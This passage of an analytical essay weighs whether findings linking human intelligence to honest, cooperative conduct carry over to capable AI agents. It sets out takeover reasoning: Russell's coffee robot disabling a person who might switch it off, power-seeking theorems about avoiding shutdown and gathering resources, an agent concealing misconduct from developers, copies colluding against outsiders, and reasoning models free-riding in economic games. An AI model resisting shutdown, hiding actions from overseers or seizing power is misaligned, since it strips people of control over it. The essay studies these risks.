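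However, many of these measures assess how much people enjoy thinking or rely on it, rather than their ability. Bostyn and colleagues gave intelligence tests to 675 people across three studies and found correlations of -0.02 with utilitarian judgement and 0.04 with rule-based judgement. They suggest that any link with reflection comes from people's motivation to think, not their ability. The results varied considerably between studies, so a weak link with ability remains possible.

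Reflection doesn't always lead people to the utilitarian answer. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral rules. It also notes that time pressure has made people less utilitarian in some experiments, made them more utilitarian in others, and had no effect in the rest.

Even a strong link would not show that more intelligent people have better moral views, because philosophers disagree about whether it is right to push the man. These dilemmas also barely test the more demanding side of utilitarianism, which is helping strangers as readily as oneself or one's family.

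### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, covers a wider range of moral views. Its current questionnaire has questions on six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. In *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, Zakharin and Bates (2025) gave the questionnaire to 1,320 UK residents across two studies, and registered their plan for the second study in advance.

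In the first study, general intelligence had a link of -0.24 with the "binding" foundations, which hold groups together (such as loyalty, authority and purity), and -0.19 with the "individualising" ones (care and equality). In the second study, the figures were -0.25 and -0.18. If we treat these as correlations, the more intelligent of two people would endorse care and equality more strongly about 44% of the time.

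People with higher cognitive ability care less about authority and purity, which is unsurprising, but their lower scores on care are harder to explain. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* points out that the study can't show causation, relies on self-reports and covers a single Western country. The results could also come from how people answer questionnaires. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, which would raise their scores on all six foundations. If people with lower cognitive ability do this more often, those with higher ability will seem to have weaker morals on every foundation.

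A study of over 15,000 Australians matches only half of the British result. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that more intelligent people placed less value on tradition, conformity and security, but more on benevolence and on universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature. Researchers often score each value in such surveys relative to the person's other values, which removes the effect of a general tendency to agree. If this study was scored that way, the two results may be compatible, because more intelligent people could agree less strongly with moral statements in general and still rank kindness above obedience.

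### From reasoning to conduct

In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies that compared people's moral reasoning with their behaviour. Roughly three quarters of them found that people with more advanced moral reasoning behaved better. The evidence was strongest for delinquency and weaker for honesty and altruism. Blasi found little sign that people at the highest stages of moral reasoning were better at resisting pressure to conform when they had to act.

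Later meta-analyses support Blasi's main finding. In 2006, Geert Jan Stams and colleagues pooled 50 studies and found that young delinquents scored about 0.76 standard deviations lower in moral reasoning than others their age. A gap remained after they allowed for intelligence. But many of the delinquents were in institutions, where fear of punishment may shape how people reason, so being caught could have caused some of the gap. Studies that follow offenders to see who offends again partly avoid this problem, and they find a weaker link. Eveline van Vugt and colleagues reported in 2011 that moral reasoning correlated at 0.20 with not reoffending.

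On these figures, ability can improve conduct only slightly through better moral reasoning. If ability correlates with moral reasoning at 0.4, and moral reasoning with conduct at 0.2, the path through moral reasoning adds only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the correlation between ability and conduct.

### Professors of ethics

Ethics professors think about right and wrong more carefully than most people. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) summarise their studies comparing ethicists' behaviour with that of other philosophers and, in some cases, professors in other departments. Where they could, they observed behaviour instead of asking about it. For example, they sent professors emails that seemed to come from students and checked who replied. Ethicists answered 62%, other philosophers 59% and professors in other fields 58%, a difference small enough to be chance.

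Ethicists voted about as often as their colleagues, were no more likely to pay their conference fees, and left as many cups behind in meeting rooms. Of the university library books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing, compared with 5.7% of those on other areas of philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust had chosen fairly obscure titles, but the borrowers who kept them may still have been students.

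Across 17 measures, Schwitzgebel and Rust counted bad or questionable behaviour in 20.8% of observations of ethicists and 21.1% of observations of other philosophers. The data are compatible with the ethicists' true rate being anywhere from 1.5 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher. However, some of the norms are debatable, and minor lapses such as leaving a coffee cup behind are weak evidence of how someone would act if a friend were in danger.

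Ethicists do seem to hold different moral opinions from other professors. In a survey, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the other philosophers (33%) and not clearly less than the professors in other fields (45%). Across all the issues surveyed, ethicists' behaviour matched their stated views no better than that of the other two groups.

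All of these people are professors, so the comparison is about training and reflection, not ability. The finding also comes from a single team, and Schwitzgebel and Rust say others should confirm it. But if years of professional moral reasoning make so little difference to everyday conduct, a few extra points on a reasoning test seem unlikely to make much difference either.

### Private dice

Cheating experiments measure conduct more directly. Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point earned half an hour's early release from the base on Thursday. Nobody can tell whether a particular soldier lied, but honest reports should average 3.5 across a large group.

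Soldiers who had scored too low on the army's entrance assessment to qualify for officer training reported die rolls averaging 4.21, while those who had qualified reported rolls averaging 3.5. The correlation between assessment score and reported roll was only about -0.20, but chance accounts for most of the variation in rolls, so the correlation with lying itself must be considerably stronger.

The army's score also reflects school records and, for men, an interview in which the interviewer tries to judge their honesty. Ruffle and Tobol therefore repeated the experiment for cash with 156 civilians in a Jerusalem shopping mall, and gave them a short Raven test and the cognitive reflection test. People who scored higher on either test reported lower numbers. How honest people said they were did not predict the numbers they reported.

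The detailed results suggest that the abler civilians weren't entirely honest:

| Number reported | 40 lowest scorers on the Raven test | 88 highest scorers | Expected if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 8% | 19% | 33% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% | 17% |
| 4 or 5 | 43% | 49% | 33% |
| 6 | 48% | 11% | 17% |

The low scorers claimed far more sixes than chance would produce. The high scorers claimed slightly fewer sixes than expected by chance, but only 17 of the 88 reported a one or a two, when chance would give about 29. Some of them probably reported a low roll as a four or five, which pays nearly as well as a six and looks less suspicious. The soldiers who qualified for officer training were closer to what honest reporting would produce, though they too reported fewer sixes than expected.

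Ruffle and Tobol think more able people see the less obvious downsides of lying, such as the risk of being caught by a hidden camera or having to think of themselves as cheats. They add that the result might reverse where the downsides are obvious and the opportunity to cheat is hard to spot.

Other studies disagree about whether more intelligent people deceive less. In 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May estimated a correlation of -0.50 to -0.60 between intelligence and deception, from tests of over 10,000 children. However, many of their tests gave children a chance to cheat on schoolwork, and a child who knows the answers has little reason to cheat. Toke Fosgaard and colleagues found in 2013 that people who did better on the cognitive reflection test were more likely to cheat. *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* reports more deception among people who are both outgoing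 and intelligent.

Lying may also take mental effort. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had people report private die rolls while remembering strings of letters. In two of three experiments, people lied less when the strings were longer. If effort stops some people from lying, greater ability should make lying easier, even if it also makes the drawbacks clearer. The Israeli result is therefore weak evidence about lies that take more skill than naming a number.

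### Defending what one already believes

People can also use their intelligence to convince themselves that they are right. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a table of made-up results. Some participants saw results for a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers as results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the data support gun control. Researchers can reverse the result by swapping the labels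 on the table.

More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better only when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed with each other more than the least numerate did. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively. For example, a supporter of gun control who dislikes the first impression from comparing 223 with 107 may check the percentages and find the mistake, while an equally skilled opponent accepts that impression without checking.

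The finding became famous, but it has not replicated well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people favoured their own side, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. In an email reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their sample differed from the original in size and in its range of numeracy and political views. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021).

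Stagnaro and colleagues then ran a test designed to meet Kahan's objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American public, after one of the original researchers had agreed that the panel was suitable. Participants saw data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half seemed more biased, although that difference could be due to chance.

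This is good evidence against the claim that numerate people are especially biased when they read such tables. But numeracy didn't reduce the average bias either. Most moral and political arguments also leave more room for choosing among reasons than a table, which has one right answer. In research published in 1991, David Perkins and colleagues asked people to list arguments on both sides of a public issue. People with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side, but no more for the other side.

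## Whether the human findings carry over to AI agents

Someone who expects capable AI agents to behave well because capable people do relies on a chain of four claims:

1. Among people, higher ability goes with conduct that is better, or at least no worse.
2. Whatever produces this pattern in people also operates in AI agents.
3. It keeps working at levels of ability and power that no person has had.
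4. It restrains the pursuit of power over others, as well as petty cheating and theft.

The human evidence supports a modest version of the first claim. More intelligent people have fewer criminal convictions, cooperate more when cooperation benefits them, and are about as likely as anyone else to be manipulative. Any of the other claims could still be false. If each had a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

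If the human findings don't carry over to AI agents, that would not show that AI agents will seek power. We would have to estimate the danger from other evidence. The pessimistic inference, from human dominance over animals to machine dominance over humans, depends on a similar chain of assumptions. If people dominate other species partly because evolution gave them a desire for status, a machine without that desire may not follow the pattern.

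### Causes that an AI agent may lack

Nobody has established why abler people behave somewhat better, but the research suggests several causes:

| Likely cause in people | Would an AI agent have it? | Effect on power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer slips in carrying out a plan | Probably, as agents improve | Helps any plan, including a hostile one |
| Patience | Depends on its goals and training | Favours cooperation, but also long-term investment in power |
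| Good legal ways to get what one wants | Sometimes, but without a career to lose | Restrains only while the legal route works better |
| Evolved social motives, such as sympathy and shame | Not by inheritance, perhaps by learning from people | Restrains if the agent really has them |
| Upbringing | Training may play a similar part | Depends on what the training rewards |
| Rivals of similar strength, under law | Depends on how far the agent outgrows them | Restrains until the agent can win |

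The causes that an AI agent is most likely to share with humans are also the least informative about its intentions. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, people with lower intelligence scores often ruined profitable partnerships by making mistakes. A very capable AI agent should make fewer mistakes, but that would help it pursue harmful goals as well as cooperative ones.

Patience, too, has two effects, keeping a player loyal to a partner in a long game but also making a lasting advantage over that partner more attractive. Suppose gaining control of something takes 10 units of effort now and brings a benefit of 1 unit a year from next year onwards. An agent that values each year at 80% of the year before values the total benefit at 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 4 units, so it doesn't make the effort. At 95%, the benefit is worth 19 units, so the agent does.

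Many able people stay out of crime because they have legal alternatives, but most of these have no close equivalent for an AI agent. An agent has no salary and can't go to prison. Its developers can retrain it or switch it off, which might deter an agent that cares about either outcome. But the threat works only to the extent that the agent expects them to notice what it did, so an agent that is good at hiding has less to fear, like a burglar the police rarely catch.

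In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador point out that AI systems did not go through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. This is a good reason not to assume that machines have human ambition or jealousy, and also not to assume that they have human sympathy or shame. Systems that learn from human writing may pick up some of each, but we can't learn in what proportion from studies of people's IQs.

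Upbringing is the most promising similarity, because people, like AI systems, acquire much of their character by learning. Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope, who research how to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, think their field has neglected this similarity. People are the one well-documented case of general intelligences that come to care about particular things, so there must be some explanation of how that happens, and it might help in designing AI. Supporters compare this with flight, since the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton.

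Critics replied that people treat each other decently partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that they treat much weaker creatures, such as farm animals, far worse. Turner and Pope's supporters answered that some people become vegans, so concern for the weak can develop in an intelligent mind, and researchers should find out how. Vegans do show that such concern is possible, but most people eat meat, so the example gives less reason to expect that AI agents would develop it.

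Turner and Pope also want to understand why things usually go well between people, rather than extrapolate from the fact that they do. A correlation between test scores and convictions provides very little evidence about the mechanism.

### Beyond the range of the studies

In the Swedish registers, the estimated risk of a violent conviction falls from 5.7% at an IQ of 100 to 2.5% at 115. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would be below 0.1% at an IQ of 175. But only about one person in 3.5 million scores that high, so even a sample of 700,000 men probably contains none. Any estimate in that range is a guess that assumes the trend continues.

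An AI agent has no place on the IQ curve, because IQ only compares people with one another. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, whereas a machine can be far better than any person at some tasks and worse than a child at others. If more intelligent people behave better because they are good at foreseeing how others will react, for instance, a machine that is excellent at mathematics but poor at foresight might not behave better.

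One forum commenter criticized the optimistic extrapolation from humans to AI with an analogy to rockets. Big rockets such as the Saturn V blow up less often than the small ones that start-ups build, but that is no reason to trust a hastily assembled rocket a hundred times bigger. Another commenter replied that big rockets are safer because engineers spend more on testing them, and asked what similar explanation there is for why intelligence and goals seem to be related in humans if they are independent in machines.

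Several of the explanations in the table above depend on the effort that parents, schools, employers and courts put into making people behave well. Abler people may respond better to that effort or have more to lose by behaving badly. If so, building a much more capable machine without a similar effort would leave out a cause of the good behavior seen in people.

### LeCun, Zador and Russell on the drive to dominate

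LeCun and Zador also give examples from animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance either. Since males and females of one species presumably differ little in intelligence, they attribute the difference in behaviour to testosterone. These examples are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate.

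The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that no such drive is necessary. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public argument from 2019. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button.

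Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the person interferes is 5%. The robot's expected value is 0.95 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button first. The robot has no hatred or ambition, and a psychologist who tested it for a power motive would find none. So the finding that more able people are no more domineering than others doesn't apply to Russell's example.

The result depends on there being no penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty were equivalent to a tenth of a coffee, pressing would be worth only 0.9, and the robot would leave the person alone. Zador similarly objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch without hurting anybody. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

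LeCun's main answer was that designers would build in safeguards. He compared the coffee robot to a car without brakes and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He had several other answers:

- the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee;
- designers can add new terms to its objective when it misbehaves, much as education and laws shape people;
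- even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses;
- a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it if both had similar computing power.

A safeguard works well in the example as long as the designer thought of the right one. If the robot loses 10 coffees' worth of reward for switching off the person, pressing the button is never worthwhile. But if the robot can also lock the person out of the room, and nobody has set a penalty for that, locking the door brings the expected reward back up to 1. Richard Mallah, another participant, said more generally that there are too many caveats to write each of them into an objective.

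LeCun cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell took the same case as evidence that a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both are right. People can correct such mistakes when they notice them and still control the system, so the example is less reassuring about a system that could prevent the correction.

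LeCun also argued that goals an agent adopts as a means to other goals are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. But orangutans may have little use for power over other orangutans. Participants who gained autonomy wanted power less afterwards, which suggests that people want power at least partly as a means to an end.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that the two sides differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not be, because humanity's survival was at stake. Bengio also worried that a greedy or foolish person might deliberately release a dangerous system, which good safeguards in everyone else's systems would not prevent.

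Turner later complained that the participants had argued without settling on one environment. Russell had specified an environment in which pressing the button carried no penalty, while Zador was imagining one with retaliation. Whether seeking power is the best plan depends on what the agent can do, what penalty each action carries and which goals the agent might have. Once someone specifies these, the participants can discuss how likely power-seeking is to be the best plan, or how likely training is to produce it.

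### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do specify the environment, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define a state's power as the average reward the agent could earn from then on by acting optimally, averaged over many different sets of rewards.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With ten states to choose from, it can expect 10/11, so in this model an agent with more options has more power.

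Turner and colleagues then ask how often keeping those options is best. If an agent could end up in three places, one of which is shutdown, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other four. If it had 1,000 other places to settle, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 arrangements.

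In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost reaches a single "game over" state but could reach thousands of others by staying alive. Staying alive is therefore the better strategy under most possible rewards, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

The theorems cover agents that act optimally in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers don't pick rewards at random and usually try to specify good ones.

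This last point is central to Thorstad's criticism. Thorstad imagines a choice between robbing an old lady and helping her across the street. Swapping the values Thorstad gives these outcomes would make robbery the preferred choice. If the options also included blackmail and murder, most arrangements of the values would favour a crime. That wouldn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one, because nothing in Thorstad's upbringing made those arrangements likely.

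Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most rewards favour going there, so designers could make an agent safe just by adding more of them. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that these states were all much the same. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose, and the argument about shutdown is much weaker too.

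I'd add nothing to the theorems themselves, which are sound, but Thorstad's objections do limit what they can predict about a trained agent.

 The proofs hold whatever the rewards are, while a forecast needs to know which rewards or goals training is likely to produce.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises the "wise fool" problem, which is that many models assume an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why it shouldn't. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. That is decent evidence of moral understanding but weaker evidence about conduct, since even in people moral reasoning predicts behaviour only loosely.

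The same paper discusses an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides resources among regions of the universe. If the agent cares about a region only up to some limit, it will strip that region of resources whenever doing so gains it more than that limit elsewhere. For example, an agent that would give up at most 5 units to keep a region intact will sacrifice it for a gain of 6. Thorstad replies that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live. The model is still a useful warning about the human findings, because abler people seem only slightly more generous in some studies, and slightly more concern for others is not much protection when the potential gain is very large.

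In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow makes weaker assumptions about the environment and gets weaker results. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. Between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two, Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In one example with three options, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and about a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. Sia is also more likely to choose options that preserve its present desires and options that give it more choices later.

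Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources as such. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing despite the drawbacks. We can't assume that the drawbacks would be small for Sia, since what counts as a drawback depends on what Sia wants.

One critic objected that comparing options in pairs hides the effect that matters. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to nine, and Sia's preferences among the ten rooms are random. Each of the nine rooms is as likely to be worse than the single room as better, but there is a nine in ten chance that the best room is one of the nine. If acquiring technology or money is like opening the second door, most good plans could begin with it.

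This is close to the bias towards more choices that Gallow accepts. In a reply to critics, Gallow pointed out that this bias can conflict with the bias towards predictability, and admitted having no idea which would be stronger in a given case. Gallow also asked those who reject this way of picking desires to propose a better one. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is open to dispute. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

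### When great power is within reach

Tarsney's result is the most useful for interpreting ordinary people's restraint. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about and how reliably it can do so. If one position lets an agent achieve everything that another does and something else too, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position is better in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually qualifies, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the result that its death would have brought.

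Real choices are rarely that clear. Tarsney describes a choice between two kinds of power. With ten possible outcomes, the first kind lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12, with the other nine at 1 in 12 each.

| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
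| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. How these two rank depends on what the agent wants, as with the powers of the judge and the banker.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. An agent that cares only about outcomes could have nothing better, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that could gain such power than about agents in a world "much like the present-day human world", where even the most powerful can't hope to gain that much and trying to is risky.

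The same preferences can lead to opposite behaviour when the chance of success differs. Suppose an agent values absolute power at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and a quiet life at 0.6. An attempt with a chance p of success has an expected value of p, so the agent should try only if p is above 0.6. For an ordinary person, p is practically zero, so someone with these preferences would obey the law, refuse to join a coup and probably score low on a questionnaire about wanting to rule. A machine with the same preferences and a 90% chance of success would try to take power.

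We should therefore expect ordinary people to show restraint whether they are decent or merely weak. This holds at every level of ability in the earlier studies, since an extra 30 IQ points doesn't give anybody a serious chance of ruling the world.

Thorstad's alternative explanation is that most people find the prospect of world domination unappealing, even apart from the low odds. That is plausible, and an AI agent might have a similar attitude. But almost nobody has had to turn down a realistic chance of it. The closest findings involve much smaller opportunities, and they are not very reassuring. Indian ministers grew richer faster than the candidates they had beaten, experimental leaders took more for themselves when they had more power, and more able players pressed harder when they knew their partner was less able.

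Tarsney doesn't claim that AI agents' goals will be close to random. They might have goals that make power unattractive, or goals good enough that their power would do no harm. Tarsney also assumes that agents always maximise expected value, and leaves aside the possibility that they dislike power-seeking itself. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. For example, if each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping that another suggests, they all have complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

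### One mind or thousands of copies

The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, doubts that high intelligence alone would make a machine powerful. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent; physicists, for example, don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together, so training AI systems to excel at tasks such as coding may not bring them much closer to power.

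This fits the Swedish evidence fairly well, since politicians and chief executives were more able than average, but many equally able men never held such posts. Among Swedish chief executives, ability carried more than twice as much weight as height, which contradicts Patel's other suggestion, that extreme power may be less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height. Ability also matters even if other traits do too, since very few people with an IQ of 70 become president.

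Patel expects intelligence to matter more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him could build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

A commenter on Patel's essay replied that an AI system could be such a group by itself, since developers can run thousands of nearly identical copies of one model. A human group needs a physicist's knowledge, a politician's feel for other people and enough workers, and its members quarrel about who is in charge. Copies of one system might have all of these skills and share the same goals. If so, we should look at how capable groups treat outsiders rather than at studies of individuals.

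Copies might also cooperate more easily than people do. In the Warwick prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. Two copies that always make the same choice can only get one of those results, so cooperating is better even if they never meet again. If their choices might differ, cooperating still has the higher expected value whenever the partner has more than a 62% chance of making the same choice. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Copies can also behave differently if they have different instructions or information.

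Cooperation of this kind can harm people outside the group. When the members of a price-fixing cartel never cheat each other, their customers pay higher prices. An army whose soldiers trust one another is more dangerous to its enemies. In the experiments that link intelligence with cooperation, no third party stood to lose when the players worked together, so the results can't show how more intelligent groups treat outsiders. Patel's own example is discouraging, because Britain's inventive and well-organised society used its strength to rule other people.

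If the copies had hostile goals, the qualities that make able people good partners would make the copies more effective at pursuing them together. But none of this means that the copies would have hostile goals, or even goals of their own.

### How far the evidence should move an estimate

Suppose somebody thinks, before considering any human data, that highly capable AI agents have a 30% chance of seeking power over people, which is odds of 30 to 70. To take account of the human findings, we multiply these odds by how likely the findings would be if such agents did seek power, divided by how likely they would be if they didn't. If that ratio is 0.8, the odds become 24 to 70, a probability of about 26%.

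| Findings are this many times as likely if capable AI seeks power | New estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 34% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 8% |

The ratio is hard to choose directly, but we can estimate it from the chance that the human pattern carries over to AI agents. Suppose that chance is 20%, and that the estimated chance of power-seeking falls to 10% if the pattern carries over and stays at 30% if it doesn't. The overall estimate is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. Lowering it to 18% would require a 60% chance that the pattern carries over.

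More studies of people wouldn't help much unless they also made it more likely that the pattern carries over to AI agents. Even if they proved that more capable people never seek power, an estimate based on a 20% chance of carrying over could fall no lower than 24%. The studies of games, crime and personality all depend on the same uncertain step from people to machines, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate evidence and multiply by 0.8 for each.

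A ratio close to 1 seems most reasonable for most of the findings. Fewer slips and better careers could explain much of the good conduct of more intelligent people, and neither gives an AI agent a reason not to seek power. The absence of a link between ability and manipulativeness is weak evidence against the idea that intelligence itself makes minds ruthless, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on that idea. Some findings, such as the higher ability of people who reach powerful positions, point slightly the other way. Someone who thinks training gives AI systems something very like a human upbringing could reasonably choose a lower ratio.

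The starting figure of 30% should also leave out what one already believes about clever people, or that belief will be counted twice. This is hard to do. Myers and Everett warn that people tend to infer good motives from a machine's intelligence, which may distort how the public judges the safety of AI. Someone whose first guess feels low may already have applied their beliefs about people to machines without noticing.

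## What tests of AI agents show

Researchers can also study AI systems directly by giving models of different ability the same games and tasks. If more capable systems reliably behaved better, nobody would need to rely on uncertain inferences from human data. So far, a system's developer and training seem to explain its behavior much better than its ability does.

The systems in these tests are language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing how to continue a text. Developers then train them further, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. An AI agent is usually such a model given a task and some tools.

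### What changes along with ability

Many studies compare an older model with its successor. The successor is usually more capable, but its developer has also changed the training data and rewards, often to correct faults in the old model. If the new model behaves better, the improvement may come entirely from those changes rather than from its greater capability.

Comparing large and small models of the same generation is somewhat cleaner, because developers often train them on similar data. But the training methods sometimes differ, and a small model may behave badly just because it misunderstands the task.

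Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using one model with extended reasoning switched on or off. When reasoning is on, the model writes out a long chain of working before answering, which makes it better at mathematics and planning. However, this changes how long the model thinks rather than its underlying ability, much as a time limit does in experiments on people. Many studies compare a "reasoning model" with an ordinary model from the same developer, but the two were trained differently.

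### Games played once

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a public goods game with four players. Each player had 100 points and either kept them all or put them all into a fund, which was doubled and split equally among the four. A player who contributed therefore lost 50 points overall, and each of the other three gained 50.

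GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58%. Both instructions may have hinted at an answer, though. A request to reconsider suggests that the first choice was wrong, and in one trial the last reasoning step GPT-4o listed for itself was to ensure self-interest.

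Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from four developers, again with 100 trials of each game:

| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
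| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version was less generous in every case, but the drop in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 3 to 93 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest case of a single model tested with reasoning on and off, and its cooperation hardly changed. The large drop from GPT-4o to o1 may be due more to differences in their training than to reasoning itself.

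It is also hard to tell how kind the ordinary models were. The instructions didn't say what to aim for, so a model might pick the option that sounds nicer without weighing what it would give up, much as confused people can look generous in one-shot games. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human ratings favours such answers, while reasoning techniques draw partly on programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They did not test this explanation.

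The o1 model was also less willing to give up points to punish a player who had taken points from somebody else. It did so in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. It seems to have interfered less with other players, which gives little support to the idea that it wanted power over them.

The study takes its title from an earlier finding by Rand and colleagues that people who decide quickly are more generous. Later pooled experiments found almost no such effect in people, so these language models don't closely match the human pattern, and some show a far larger effect than people do.

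### Repeated games

In the same study, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds without knowing how long it would last. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but GPT-4o gradually contributed less. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

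This is nearly the opposite of what happened at Warwick, where the abler students learned to cooperate because cooperating earned them more. But those students played a two-person game, in which a player can retaliate against a cheat without hurting anyone else. They also had dozens of matches to learn in.

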